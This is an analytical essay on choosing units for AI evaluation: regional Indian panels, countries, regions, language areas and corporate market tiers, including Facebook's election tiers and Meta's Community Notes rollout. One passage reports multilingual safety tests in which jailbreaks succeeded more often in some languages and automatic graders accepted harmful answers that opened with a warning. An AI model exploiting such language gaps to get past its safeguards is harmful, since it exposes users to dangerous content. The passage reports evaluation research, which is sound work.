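| All five panels match, GPT-4o's first pass, appendix | 75 of 106 | 70.8% |
| Two panels match, strict rule | depends on the pair | 60.1% to 68.3% |

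"Mostly regional" is therefore true under the strict rule and false under the loose one. Neither rule is right for every purpose. The difference between silk and silk-and-cotton would rarely matter in a chatbot's answer. But when asked about games at harvest festivals, the South panel named jallikattu, a bull-taming sport, and the Central panel named kite flying, which no sensible rule would count as the same answer. Even on the loosest count, the panels disagreed on 29% of the questions that all of them could answer. That makes a single national answer key risky for questions about customs, but it does not show that most Indian customs are regional.

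### How the models did on INDICA

Madhusudan and colleagues gave the questions to eight models. The newest, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the scores are for an earlier generation.

When a question named the sub-national region, the eight models were fully correct on 13.4% to 20.9% of the 1,630 items and wrong on 10.6% to 17.8%. The remaining answers, well over half for every model, were partly correct. With half marks for partly correct answers, all the models scored between 49.5% and 52.6%.

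Most of the partly correct answers seem to have lost marks for saying too much. Madhusudan and colleagues examined 100 of them from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that 89 added material to the gold answer. For a question about colours to avoid in West India, the gold answer was black during auspicious holidays, and models added points about mourning, the new moon and particular weekdays. The paper treats such additions as a sign of generic knowledge. That may be right, but the marking scheme doesn't distinguish generic additions from true details that the five paid participants, with 611 questions to get through, may not have bothered to type.

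Gemini 3 Flash, one of the eight models tested, also marked the answers. Human reviewers agreed with its marks on 87% to 88% of a sample of 200 answers. Its marking doesn't seem biased towards its own answers, since it had the lowest share of fully correct answers.

A second test left out the place name and asked the models to choose between the panels' answers, which were not labeled by region. A model with no preference would choose each sub-national region's answer about 20% of the time. All eight models chose the Central answer (24.7% to 28.8%) and the North answer (22.4% to 26.1%) more often than that, and most chose the West and East answers less often. The test had only 79 questions. The researchers ran each one 30 times, which gives a more reliable estimate of how a model answers those questions but doesn't show how it would answer others.

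They suggest that the bias comes from the dominance of Hindi, spoken mainly in the North and Centre, in Indian-language web text and from the influence of Hindi-language film and other media, but they didn't test this explanation. When questions named the place, the models did about equally well everywhere, with differences of three to five percentage points in fully correct answers. So the bias appears mainly when a user doesn't say where she lives, and most users probably don't. If an evaluation's answer key came from Delhi and Bhopal, a model with this bias would get a good score for "India".

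### The anthropologists' objection

INDICA replaces one large unit with five smaller ones. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 20 culture benchmarks and raises a more basic objection, that most treat culture as a stock of facts or survey answers that a group possesses. Anthropologists have largely given up this view and study culture as something people do in particular situations and often argue about.

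AlKhamissi and colleagues list the use of the nation-state as a proxy for culture as one of six faults, and they find it in six benchmarks. SeaExam and CulturalAtlas, for example, assign norms to whole countries in statements that begin "In Chinese culture". AlKhamissi and colleagues draw on the anthropologists Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson, who argued in 1992 that nation-states are political constructions shaped by colonial history and movement across borders, rather than natural cultural units. A country label also misclassifies people who have moved. LLM-GLOBE, another of the six benchmarks, treats Arabic as the language of "Middle Eastern culture" and so overlooks Arabic speakers who live elsewhere.

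The objection to assumed consensus also applies to INDICA. AlKhamissi and colleagues want benchmarks to record disagreement as information about a culture, whereas INDICA's four-of-five rule removes it. If three people on a panel describe one custom for welcoming a baby and two describe another, perhaps because they belong to different religions, that part of India gets no gold answer and the question is left out of its score. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that customs may also vary by religion, caste and gender, and between town and country, and say they don't want to replace one form of stereotyping with another.

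The critique is persuasive as a warning about what a country score means, but much less complete as a guide to building a better test. It is a position paper about handpicked benchmarks, and it doesn't measure how often a country label leads an evaluator to a wrong conclusion. Its sorting of the benchmarks is also debatable, since it doesn't list NormAd, which tests etiquette in 75 countries, among those that use nations as a proxy. One remedy it proposes is to compare how people use a concept such as kinship or freedom in legal, religious, activist and everyday talk. This could teach an evaluator a great deal, but it is hard to see how to turn it into a score.

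AlKhamissi and colleagues would still keep the country as "one layer among many", useful for regulatory needs among other things. A benchmark can follow this advice by using the national border as its outer limit and dividing the population inside it. Hew, Low and colleagues (2025) did something like this for Malaysia in *MyCulture*. They complain that multi-country benchmarks tend to be "monocultural at the national level". Their own questions cover several ethnic groups and religions and distinguish East from West Malaysia.

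MyCulture's questions are all in Malay, the national language, so its scores don't show how well a model serves Malaysians who would ask in Tamil or Chinese. The score for "Malaysia" also depends heavily on the form of the questions. When Hew and colleagues repeated 1,326 multiple-choice questions without the answer options, all 14 models they tested scored at least 17 percentage points lower.

### Variation within and between countries

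Researchers who study values were debating whether countries are a useful unit of comparison long before anyone tested a chatbot. Much of their work builds on that of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared countries by their average answers to survey questions about topics such as individualism and deference to authority. Critics have long objected that people within a country differ too much for these averages to be meaningful.

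In *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016), Taras, Steel and Kirkman combined the results of 558 studies that had used Hofstede's framework. They found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries rather than between them. They concluded that country is often a poor proxy for culture, and that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes.

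Minkov and Hofstede defended the country as a unit for comparing cultures in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?* (2012). They took average answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, for 299 sub-national regions in 28 countries, and used a statistical procedure to group the regions by how similar their averages were. The great majority grouped with other parts of their own country. Regions on either side of a border rarely grouped together, which should have happened often if national culture were a fiction.

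These findings can both be true, even though they sound incompatible. Suppose a survey measures a value on a scale where the total variance is 100, of which 80 lies within countries and 20 between them. A typical gap between two countries' averages is then √(20 + 20), or about 6.3 points. If we pick one person at random from each country, the difference between their scores varies around that gap with a standard deviation of √(80 + 80), or about 12.6 points, twice the size of the gap. If the scores follow a bell curve, the person from the higher-scoring country will have the higher score only about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

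If we compare the averages of 100 people from a sub-national region of each country, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 12.6 points to about 1.3, because averaging over 100 people divides the variance by 100. The gap of 6.3 points is now five times the standard deviation, so the sub-national region in the higher-scoring country will score higher practically every time. Its average will also be close to those of other parts of the same country, which is the pattern Minkov and Hofstede found.

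The calculation assumes that all regions within a country have the same true average. Real regions differ somewhat, but the clustering suggests that they usually differ less on these values than countries do.

Which finding matters more depends on what the evaluation is for. Countries are a reasonable unit for testing whether a model's answers resemble a country's average survey responses. But a chatbot talks to one person at a time, and a person's country is weak evidence about their values. A model could match the Indian average perfectly and still misjudge the values of a large share of its Indian users.

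INDICA covers what people do rather than what they value, and customs can differ between places where people hold much the same values. For example, the North panel said the usual gift for new parents is jewellery, while the South panel said bangles. People in both regions may care equally about welcoming a new baby, in which case a survey of values would not show the difference that INDICA records.

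Formal rules usually apply to a whole country, though federal states such as the United States leave some of them to lower levels of government. INDICA's results fit this pattern. Agreement was highest for traffic and transport, where Madhusudan and colleagues point to nationwide standardisation, and lowest for festivals. Education had the second-highest agreement at 13.8%, which is still low for a country with national curricula and suggests that practices can differ even where rules are shared.

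INDICA can't show whether customs also cluster by nation, because all its participants came from India. The East panel had the least internal agreement, with a gold answer for 53.6% of the questions. East India borders Bangladesh, and a Bangladeshi panel answering the same questions would show whether customs in Kolkata are closer to Dhaka's or Delhi's.

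## Regions and language areas as the unit

Kolkata and Dhaka are in different countries, but people in both cities speak Bengali, and most definitions of South Asia include both. An evaluator could test a chatbot in the two cities and report the result for South Asia or for Bengali speakers.

### Who decides which countries form a region

The best-known list of regions is the UN Statistics Division's *Standard Country or Area Codes for Statistical Use*, usually called M49. It divides the continents into smaller groups of countries. According to the notes reproduced in Our World in Data's *World regions according to UN* (2023), the UN's statisticians drew these groups to be more alike in population size, demographic circumstances and the accuracy of their demographic statistics. They didn't consider language, law or custom, and the UN describes the groupings as a "statistical convenience".

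Other organisations group countries differently. M49 puts Iran in Southern Asia with India, whereas the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) puts it in the Middle East in its aid statistics. In 2019 OECD members discussed adopting the UN's regions. *Regional Groupings in the DAC Statistical System* (2019) records that members opposed moving Turkey from Europe to Asia, and Sudan from south to north of the Sahara. It also records a request to move the Caucasus countries into Europe. In the end the OECD's staff recommended leaving Europe and Asia unchanged.

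The World Bank classifies economies separately by region and by income. Its regions follow its own operations and, it says, include economies at all income levels. It bases its income groups on national income per person and updates them every July. In 2026 it moved Jordan, Micronesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Vietnam from lower-middle to upper-middle income, and Togo from low to lower-middle.

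Only some of these countries had grown much richer. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), Jordan moved up because its statisticians revised the national accounts and found the economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought. In Togo, the deciding factor was a census that reduced the population estimate by 11.7%, which on its own raises income per person by about 13%. An evaluator who reports scores by income group would have had to move both countries' results to a higher group, although daily life there had changed much less than the new label implies.

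Companies draw sales regions to suit their own organisation. Many use "EMEA", which stands for Europe, the Middle East and Africa and puts Norway and Niger in the same unit. This grouping may suit a sales manager in London, who can call customers in both countries during working hours, but few, if any, questions about health or law seem to have one right answer across the region.

### Pakistan's move out of South Asia

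On July 1, 2025, the World Bank moved Afghanistan and Pakistan from South Asia into an enlarged Middle East and North Africa region. The Bank confirms the move in *What happens when regional boundaries change*, and The News' *Quiet realignment* (2026) quotes the Bank's glossary for the date. Later that month the Bank's vice president for the new region visited Islamabad, which the World Bank (2025) called his first visit to Pakistan since the reorganisation.

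Using data for 2024, the Bank's statisticians calculated what the move did to the averages of both regions.

| Effect of the move | Middle East and North Africa | South Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 519 million to 813 million | about 2.0 billion to 1.7 billion |
| Economic output per person | more than 30% lower | 8.1% higher |
| Share of 15- to 24-year-olds in work | 19% to 27% | 30% to 28% |
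| Youth unemployment rate | 25% to 19% | 15% to 16% |

The move changed the regional averages without changing anyone's income or employment. Pakistan has nearly a third of the enlarged region's people but only 7.4% of its output, so including it lowers average output per person. South Asia's average rose because the two countries it lost were poorer than the rest of the region.

A chatbot's score for "South Asia" could change in the same way if an evaluator followed the Bank's list. India would also count for more in the score, because its share of the region's population rose from 75% to 86%. The Bank's statisticians recommend comparing figures before and after a reclassification, and looking at countries as well as regional totals. An evaluator can make both possible by publishing the list of countries and a score for each.

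### Larger samples and shared expertise

The case for regions rests largely on limited budgets. Suppose an evaluator can afford to grade 2,000 of a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot is right 80% of the time. Dividing the answers among 200 countries leaves ten for each. The standard error of a country's score is then √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 13 percentage points, which gives a margin of error of roughly 25 points either way. With seven regions instead, each has about 286 answers and the margin falls to about 5 points.

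The smaller margin of error applies only to the region's average, and only if the evaluator draws the questions from across the region. If all 286 questions for sub-Saharan Africa come from Nairobi, the evaluator has a fairly precise score only for Nairobi.

Evaluators who work by region can also share hard-to-find annotators across countries. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asia, used 18 annotators who were fluent in English and at least one Indic language. GPT-4o graded all the model responses, and the annotators checked its judgments on 3,000 of them, a 5% sample. Agreement was moderately good, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Recruiting a separate team and writing separate guidelines for each country would have cost far more.

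Such a benchmark still needs to define "South Asia". Someone who uses the World Bank's list might not expect the benchmark to cover Pakistan, and someone who uses the UN's might expect it to cover Iran.

### Ambition and caution in the "Global South"

"Global South" is a looser label than any of these. It usually means the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but no organisation maintains an agreed list. The older term "developing countries" has the same problem. Many of the UN's development targets use it, but the UN's *Update of the regional groupings for the SDG report and database 2017* states that there is no agreed method for separating developed from developing countries.

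In *Building LLMs?*, a study for the University of California, Berkeley, Popken and Raman (2026) group their results by Global South and Global North. They interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries and seven regions about language models in law, education and journalism. With some exceptions, people in the Global South used the models more ambitiously, for complex and valuable tasks, while people in the Global North were more wary of the risks. Interviewees in South America, sub-Saharan Africa, Asia, the Middle East and North Africa also tended to describe the effects on their communities as positive.

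Popken and Raman's explanation is that the models fill gaps where lawyers, teachers and journalists are in short supply. This raises both the benefits and the risks, because a wrong answer does more damage when no professional will look at it. Many people also can't use the tools at all. In some parts of Mexico, a whole school may have one computer.

Some of the examples fit the explanation better than others. One comes from Singapore, where a chatbot helps people file documents in small claims tribunals. Income per person there was $70,590 in 2023, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines stuck in lower-middle income group as World Bank raises threshold* (2024), about five times the World Bank's threshold for a high-income country. People use the chatbot because these tribunals don't involve lawyers, which has little to do with a shortage of lawyers. Other examples come from Qatar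 and the United Arab Emirates, which are also rich. In South Africa and India, journalists hand over routine sports reports to AI to spend time on harder stories, as a cautious newsroom in Europe might.

Interviews are a good way to find out what people do with a system and why, and an evaluator could turn many of these accounts into test tasks. From the Singapore example, an evaluator could test whether someone with no legal training can file a claim correctly with the chatbot's help. But the study interviewed 56 people across 24 countries and three professions, which is on average fewer than one person per profession in each country, so it can't show how common any use is. It also can't establish that the difference is between North and South, rather than between people who have a colleague to check the output and people who don't.

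Popken and Raman also interviewed AI companies. None told them that it had evaluated harms in numerous countries at once.

### Grouping places by what affects the result

Drug regulators faced a similar problem earlier. A drug may work differently in different places, but a company that wants to sell it worldwide can't run a full trial in every country. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and drug companies, addressed this in its E17 guideline. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the guideline as *General principles for planning and design of multi-regional clinical trials*, and the US Food and Drug Administration adopted it in July 2018.

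The ICH defines a multi-regional trial as one that runs in more than one region under a single protocol, the document that fixes the trial's methods in advance. Researchers then check whether the drug's effect varies and whether the variation is explained by intrinsic factors, which belong to the patient, such as genes or body weight, or by extrinsic factors, which belong to the surroundings, such as diet or medical practice.

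Under E17, researchers can pool places or people that share factors likely to change the drug's effect. A "pooled region" might combine countries with similar medical practice, even if they are far apart. A "pooled subpopulation" might combine patients with the same genetic marker, wherever they live. EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, stresses that researchers should specify the pools in the protocol, before they see any results. Otherwise a company could hide a country where the drug did badly by adding it to a pool where the drug did well. *FDA Adopts ICH Addendum on Multiregional Clinical Trials* (Mulero, 2018) lists prespecified pooling and a structured check of whether the effect is consistent across regions among the guideline's seven basic principles.

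An AI evaluator could use the same method. The Philippines and Laos could share a pool for questions about abortion law because both prohibit abortion, while Thailand and Vietnam, which allow it on request, could share another. For questions about whether a chatbot understands spoken Tagalog, the Philippines would belong with Tagalog speakers in California rather than with Laos. The pools would depend on the claim, so one evaluation might need several sets.

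Choosing pools is difficult even for drugs. DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe* reports that surveys by EFPIA and its Japanese counterpart found unclear pooling strategies to be a major reason for the limited understanding of the guideline. It describes newer guidance under which researchers first use data to identify the factors that change a drug's effect. AI evaluators know much less about which factors change a chatbot's performance, so their first pools would be partly guesswork. Even so, a written guess about which factors matter is easier to test and correct than a border that a statistics office drew for other reasons.

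### Ten languages, two models

Language is an obvious way to group countries when the system works in text or speech. French is an official language in 27 countries. Persian crosses the regional boundaries in the UN's M49 standard, with closely related forms spoken in Iran and Afghanistan (Southern Asia) and in Tajikistan (Central Asia).

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, ran the largest intergovernmental test organised by language. It tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two 2024 models that newer ones have since replaced, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The network published a summary in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives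 the full account.

The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Members translated the prompts or corrected machine translations, though some languages got only part of the set. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third model graded each response as acceptable or not. People who knew the language then graded it again, and their grade counted if the two disagreed.

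On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but all came within about 10 to 15% of it. The models were weakest against jailbreaking, where only about 50% of responses were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. In the Korean analysis, 98 attacks worked only in Korean and 29 only in English. But English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the highest-scoring language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

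*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a gap in the same direction with another 2024 model, Llama-3.1-8B. On 75 harmful requests, the model gave no unsafe responses in English but five to eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The test was small, and no native speakers checked the machine translations or the automatic grader's judgments.

Automatic grading was a serious weakness in the joint test. The grader disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones. It often accepted responses that began with a warning but still gave the harmful information. If the network had relied on this grader alone, some of the differences between languages would have come from the grader. In a later test of AI agents in English and eight other languages, reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across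 Domains* (2026), the network used two automatic graders as well as human annotators.

The joint test had other limits. The reported results come from one run per language, most languages had few annotators, and one person assessed all the Farsi responses. That person noted that the prompts were in formal Farsi, which differs substantially from the informal Farsi people may well use with a chatbot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating the results as a judgment on whether either model is safe to release.

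### Cantonese in Hong Kong and Canada

The Cantonese test shows how hard it is to separate a language score from a particular place. The team at Canada's institute that prepared the test recognised that Cantonese speakers live under many legal systems. They wrote the prompts in the Hong Kong dialect and adapted names and terms to Hong Kong, but judged the responses by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada.

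This made some prompts invalid. One was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land", but the copyright had expired in Canada on January 1, 2016, fifty years after Eliot's death. The Canadian team advised settling the regional and cultural context of later tests while choosing the prompts.

The models also rarely answered fully in Cantonese, which neither officially supported. One replied in English to 50% of the prompts, in Mandarin to 42%, and in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin to 7%. For the other, the shares were 3%, 43% and 42%. The Cantonese results therefore mostly show how safely the models answered Cantonese speakers in another language, which is useful to know but which few readers would guess from the label.

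Dividing work by language also gives some members more influence than others. Kenya annotated the Kiswahili responses and wrote the Kiswahili analysis. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya didn't choose the models or define the measures, and classifies the exercise as "extractive collaboration". That seems harsh for a project whose members discussed the definitions and annotation rules together, but Singapore did build the tools and lead the analysis. The arrangement also left Kenyans to judge Kiswahili on behalf of Tanzania, where it is a national language too.

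### Whether the language reveals the country

A language area would be a good substitute for a country if a model could tell from the language where the user lives. Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried to test this in *CULEMO* with 400 questions about emotions, such as how you would feel if you didn't tip a waiter. At least five native speakers in each of six countries chose from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral, and the majority answer counted as correct. The languages were Amharic for Ethiopia, Arabic for the United Arab Emirates, English for the United States, German for Germany, Hindi for India and Spanish for Mexico.

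Germany's and India's answer keys matched on only 29% of the questions, and even the closest pairs matched on only 55%. In Germany's key, 87% of the answers were "neutral", so a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored higher than every model tested there.

Belay and colleagues then asked models the questions with and without a sentence naming the country. They report that naming it raised GPT-4's accuracy in Hindi by 21 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in Amharic by 9, and conclude that language alone doesn't reliably convey cultural context. These two figures don't match their own tables. With the country named, GPT-4 scored 40% in Hindi, compared with 41% without it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% in Amharic, compared with 53%. The reported gains match how much higher each model scored on an easier task, choosing between positive, negative and neutral, than on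 the emotion questions without the country named.

The Hindi and Amharic results show no benefit from naming the country. This isn't very surprising, because most Hindi speakers live in India and most Amharic speakers in Ethiopia, so the language already strongly suggests the country. Arabic and Spanish would be better tests. A question in Spanish could come from Mexico, Spain or Argentina, so the conclusion that language doesn't identify a country holds for Spanish regardless of the Hindi scores.

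The tables show that the language of a prompt can matter even when the country stays the same. With Ethiopia named in both cases, GPT-4 scored 54% in English and 29% in Amharic. For India, it scored 40% in both English and Hindi. A low Amharic score can therefore mean that the model reads Amharic badly rather than that it knows little about Ethiopians. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may read Amharic much better. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in seven languages and still found that consistency across languages and alignment with a culture do not always go together.

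*MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated language from country more directly, so a prompt in Turkish could ask about a person from Germany. Seven models, released between 2023 and early 2025, wrote short texts in 13 languages. One task was to write 50 words about a person from a named country having dinner. A program then picked out items such as dishes, books and songs, and looked up their country of origin in Wikidata, a public database. To compare native with foreign languages, the study matched English with the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Nigeria, and Spanish with Mexico, Spain and Argentina. It matched each of the other 11 languages with a single place, such as Arabic with the United Arab Emirates.

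How specific the texts were, for example whether they named a particular dish or just "vegetables", depended mostly on the model and the prompt language, and little on the country. A language area is therefore a reasonable unit for assessing specificity. To judge whether the dish belongs to the right country, however, an evaluator must first decide which country the prompt is about.

Zhao and colleagues also tried Hausa and Yoruba, two of Nigeria's main languages, but dropped them because the open-source models' texts were poor and often unrelated to the prompts. Their results for Nigeria therefore include no prompts in either language.

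## Market tiers as the unit

A company might never test its chatbot in Hausa or Yoruba because Nigeria is too far down its list of markets. AI companies rarely publish such lists, so outsiders have to infer them from leaked documents, announcements in which a company gives its reasons, and the order in which tests for different countries appear.

### How a company ranks countries

The company first chooses what to measure. The obvious inputs are the number of users, revenue, and how fast each is growing. Legal exposure usually matters too, because a company gives more attention to a regulator that can fine it a percentage of its worldwide sales than to one that can only issue warnings. A company whose products spread news and rumours may add the risk of violence.

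Someone then has to combine the inputs, and the weights can matter more than the data. For example, a company might score every country from 0 to 10 on each input and add up the scores.

| Input | Large, rich country | Small country close to civil war |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 9 | 2 |
| Revenue | 9 | 1 |
| Growth | 3 | 7 |
| Legal exposure | 8 | 1 |
| Risk of violence | 1 | 10 |
| Total, all inputs equal | 30 | 21 |
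| Total, violence counted three times | 32 | 41 |

The order reverses although nothing about either country has changed.

The company then sets the cut-offs, which probably depend on the budget as much as on the scores. If it can afford its full treatment in eight countries, the top tier ends at the eighth, even if the ninth scored almost the same. The company also decides what each tier receives. At an AI company, the top tier might get local staff, new training data and a benchmark that native speakers write from scratch. The second might get a machine-translated test, and the rest nothing. Finally, the company revises the ranking, perhaps once a year with the budget, or more often if it is tracking something that changes quickly, such as political violence.

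Market tiers can rank countries by commercial value, which directs effort to places where a better product would earn the most, or by risk of harm, which directs it to places where a bad product would do the most damage. The rankings overlap because a country with more users has more people who could be harmed, but a country at war may rank high on risk and is usually a poor market for advertising. "Tier one" could mean the top of either ranking, and many real rankings seem to mix the two.

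### Facebook's election tiers

The best-documented ranking comes from Facebook, now Meta. Platformer's *The tier list*, published in October 2021, drew on internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen had disclosed to US authorities. At the end of 2019, the staff responsible for preventing harm on the network met to plan the coming year, and leaders announced which countries would get extra protection around elections.

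| Tier | Countries | What Facebook planned to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" monitoring the network continuously, dashboards, alerts to local election officials |
| One | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar resources, with less enforcement and fewer alerts outside the election period |
| Two | 22 more | No war rooms |
| Three | The rest of the world | Review of election material only if content moderators escalated it |

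Facebook put thirty countries in its top three groups and did little or no proactive work in the rest. The criteria were not public. Advertising revenue can't explain the whole list, because it included Iran, where the government had blocked Facebook since 2009 and US sanctions restricted business.

These tiers were used to allocate content moderation resources, not to test chatbots. They are relevant to AI evaluation because some of those resources were AI systems, such as classifiers, which flag posts likely to contain hate speech or misinformation. Building a classifier for a new language requires examples in that language and people who can check its decisions, and an evaluator needs much the same things.

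According to Platformer, Facebook had no misinformation classifiers for Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia in 2020, though it had put all three in its highest risk category. Ethiopia, then in a civil war, had no hate-speech classifier either. Staff estimated in an internal note that building hate-speech classifiers and improving enforcement typically took a year after the company made a country a priority. They recommended building classifiers for countries with continuing violence and relying on quicker tools where the violence was temporary. They also described the strain of responding to an Indian election, clashes in Bangladesh and protests in Pakistan within a few months.

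A high rank didn't guarantee good tools. An undated internal study of Hindu nationalist networks in India, a tier-zero country, found that much harmful content went undetected because Facebook lacked classifiers for Hindi and Bengali. The company also tried to place language experts in priority countries, and by December 2020 it had done so in six of ten "tier one" countries and in none in tier two. The election list had only five countries in tier one, so Facebook must have revised that list or used another one with the same labels.

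### Meta's reply and its ranking by risk

Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, told Platformer that this way of allocating resources followed the UN's guiding principles for business. Under these principles, a company should consider how large and severe a harm is and whether it can provide an effective remedy. She added that Facebook had native speakers moderating posts in more than 70 languages, while the UN has six official languages.

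Sissons and Isaac gave a fuller reply in *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk*, also in 2021. They write that the company reviews every six months which countries have the highest risk of violence and other offline harm. Staff look first at long-term conditions such as human rights and social tension, drawing on regional experts, the company's own data and more than 60 other sources, including databases of armed conflict. They then consider how much the company's products could affect the country, and finally current events such as elections or outbreaks of violence.

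The second step accounts for product use, but differently from a sales ranking. Sissons and Isaac refer to the share of a country's people who use the products, so a small country where nearly everyone is on Facebook can outrank a larger one where few people are. They say prioritised countries can receive more reviewers who know the language and temporary limits on the spread of posts that probably break the rules, among other measures. By October 2021 the company's automatic hate-speech detection covered languages including Hindi, Bengali, Amharic, Oromo and Burmese, so it had filled some of the gaps described in the leaked documents.

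The review is a serious answer to the charge that Facebook ranked countries only by commercial value, but outsiders can't learn from it where any country stands or how much each factor counts. Also, if classifiers take a year to build and the ranking changes every six months, a country could move up the ranking and back down before its classifiers are ready.

Size remained an explicit factor in later election work. To choose which 2024 elections needed extra preparation, Meta (2025) considered the type of election, the size of the country relative to its user base, the risk of political violence, the targeting of vulnerable groups and its own "operational capacity". The last factor concerns what Meta can do rather than how much danger people face, and Meta doesn't explain whether a country where it has few staff would get more help or less as a result.

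Between reviews, Meta can also label a country a "Temporary High-Risk Location", a market that needs more monitoring. The label can change which posts break the rules. Meta's *Video of Brazilian General's Speech* describes a video that urged people to go to Brazil's congress and supreme court after the 2022 election. Reviewers left it up, but Meta later decided that this was a mistake, because Brazil had the temporary label at the time and the video therefore broke its rule on incitement. Anyone testing an automatic moderator on that video would need to know Brazil's status at the time to mark the answer right or wrong.

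Brazil also shows that extra effort in a country isn't evidence of good results there. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) reports an experiment with election-related Facebook ads, all but one of which broke Meta's misinformation policy. Seven made misleading claims about candidates or electoral institutions, including that certain candidates were rigging the election. Amnesty concluded that Meta had failed to catch election disinformation in Brazil, which had been in the top tier in 2019. Meta may have ranked Brazil differently by 2026, but it is unlikely to have moved one of its largest markets to the bottom tier.

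### Which countries to leave out of Community Notes

In 2025 Meta asked an outside body about ranking countries. It had ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and begun replacing it with Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts. A note appears only if enough contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful. Community Notes operated only in the United States, in six languages, and Meta wanted to refine it there before taking it abroad.

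Meta asked the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, what should count as a reason to leave a country out. Meta suggested five factors: little freedom of expression, no free press, government restrictions on the internet, low digital literacy, and patterns of disagreement unlike those in the United States. The last matters because the algorithm looks for agreement between people who normally disagree, and in some countries the main divisions are ethnic rather than political. Meta also asked for a way to weigh the factors on a large scale.

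The Oversight Board replied in March 2026 with *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, which sets out seven conditions and what Meta should do about each.

| Condition in the country | The Board's advice |
|---|---|
| Repressive government and weak civil society | Leave out at first, until Meta shows that it can protect contributors' identities |
| High-risk election | Don't launch before or during it if safeguards are insufficient |
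| Crisis or protracted conflict | Don't launch |
| History of large disinformation networks | Leave out at first, until tests show that safeguards work |
| Languages that Meta can't properly support | Delay |
| Violent divisions that don't fit a single scale | Extreme caution, after tests in more familiar places |
| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Leave out |

Most of Meta's five factors remain in some form. Elections, conflict, disinformation networks and language have their own entries, but digital literacy doesn't. The Oversight Board recommended judging several of the conditions with public sources such as Freedom House's country reports and the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data Project. Outsiders could use the same sources to check Meta's decisions.

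The Board advised Meta to give more weight to conditions under which notes could cause harm, for example by exposing a contributor to arrest, than to conditions under which notes would only fail to correct misinformation. It acknowledged that this guidance couldn't be absolute, since several mild problems may add up to a good reason for leaving a country out. It also gave no numbers, so two careful people could follow the advice and exclude different countries.

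The Board's evidence also came mainly from studies of the similar programme on X, and Meta's own research before the American launch had looked only at the United States. So the Board asked for testing in each market before launch. To explain why, an expert it consulted described a country divided between liberals and conservatives where contributors happen to rate notes by whether the post supports a particular football star. The algorithm would learn the division over football and look for agreement across it rather than the political one. The word "helpful" on the rating button may also mean something slightly different in translation.

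In its June response, *Community Notes PAO*, Meta classed the Board's nonbinding recommendation as "implementing in part". It promised to update the Board on its criteria and said that its existing country rankings already covered many of the factors, but it named no country for expansion.

Users left out of a launch can be better off than those included. Meta (2026) reports that it kept using independent fact-checkers outside the United States in 2025. Users in the United States, its home market, got the new product first but lost the fact-checkers, while people in lower-priority countries that had fact-checkers kept them. Early access to the product was therefore not a sign of better protection.

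### India first in AI evaluation

A few companies have openly given market size as a reason for choosing a place for AI evaluations. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) calls India "an obvious starting point" for a series of benchmarks on languages and cultures, citing its roughly one billion people who don't use English as their primary language, its 22 official languages, and its position as ChatGPT's second-largest market. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it ranks markets by users or revenue.

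The first two reasons would hold even if OpenAI earned nothing in India, so IndQA doesn't prove that the company ranks places by commercial value. But market size was also a stated reason, and OpenAI has no such benchmark for many other countries with great linguistic diversity, including Nigeria and Indonesia.

IndQA has 2,278 questions in 12 languages on ten subjects, including food, law, literature and religion. OpenAI worked with 261 experts in India, who wrote questions in their own languages and listed what a good answer should include or avoid, with points for each item. A model grades each answer against the list, and the score is the share of available points the answer earns. The 12 languages include English and Hinglish, the mix of Hindi and English that many Indians use in conversation. The other ten leave out more than half of India's official languages, including Urdu.

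The experts included an award-winning Malayalam poet, a chess grandmaster and a professor who studies the temples of Odisha. They can write hard questions that a translated American test wouldn't contain. But they are less likely to know what a shopkeeper in Patna types into ChatGPT, so a high score on their questions wouldn't show that ChatGPT serves the typical user in its second-largest market.

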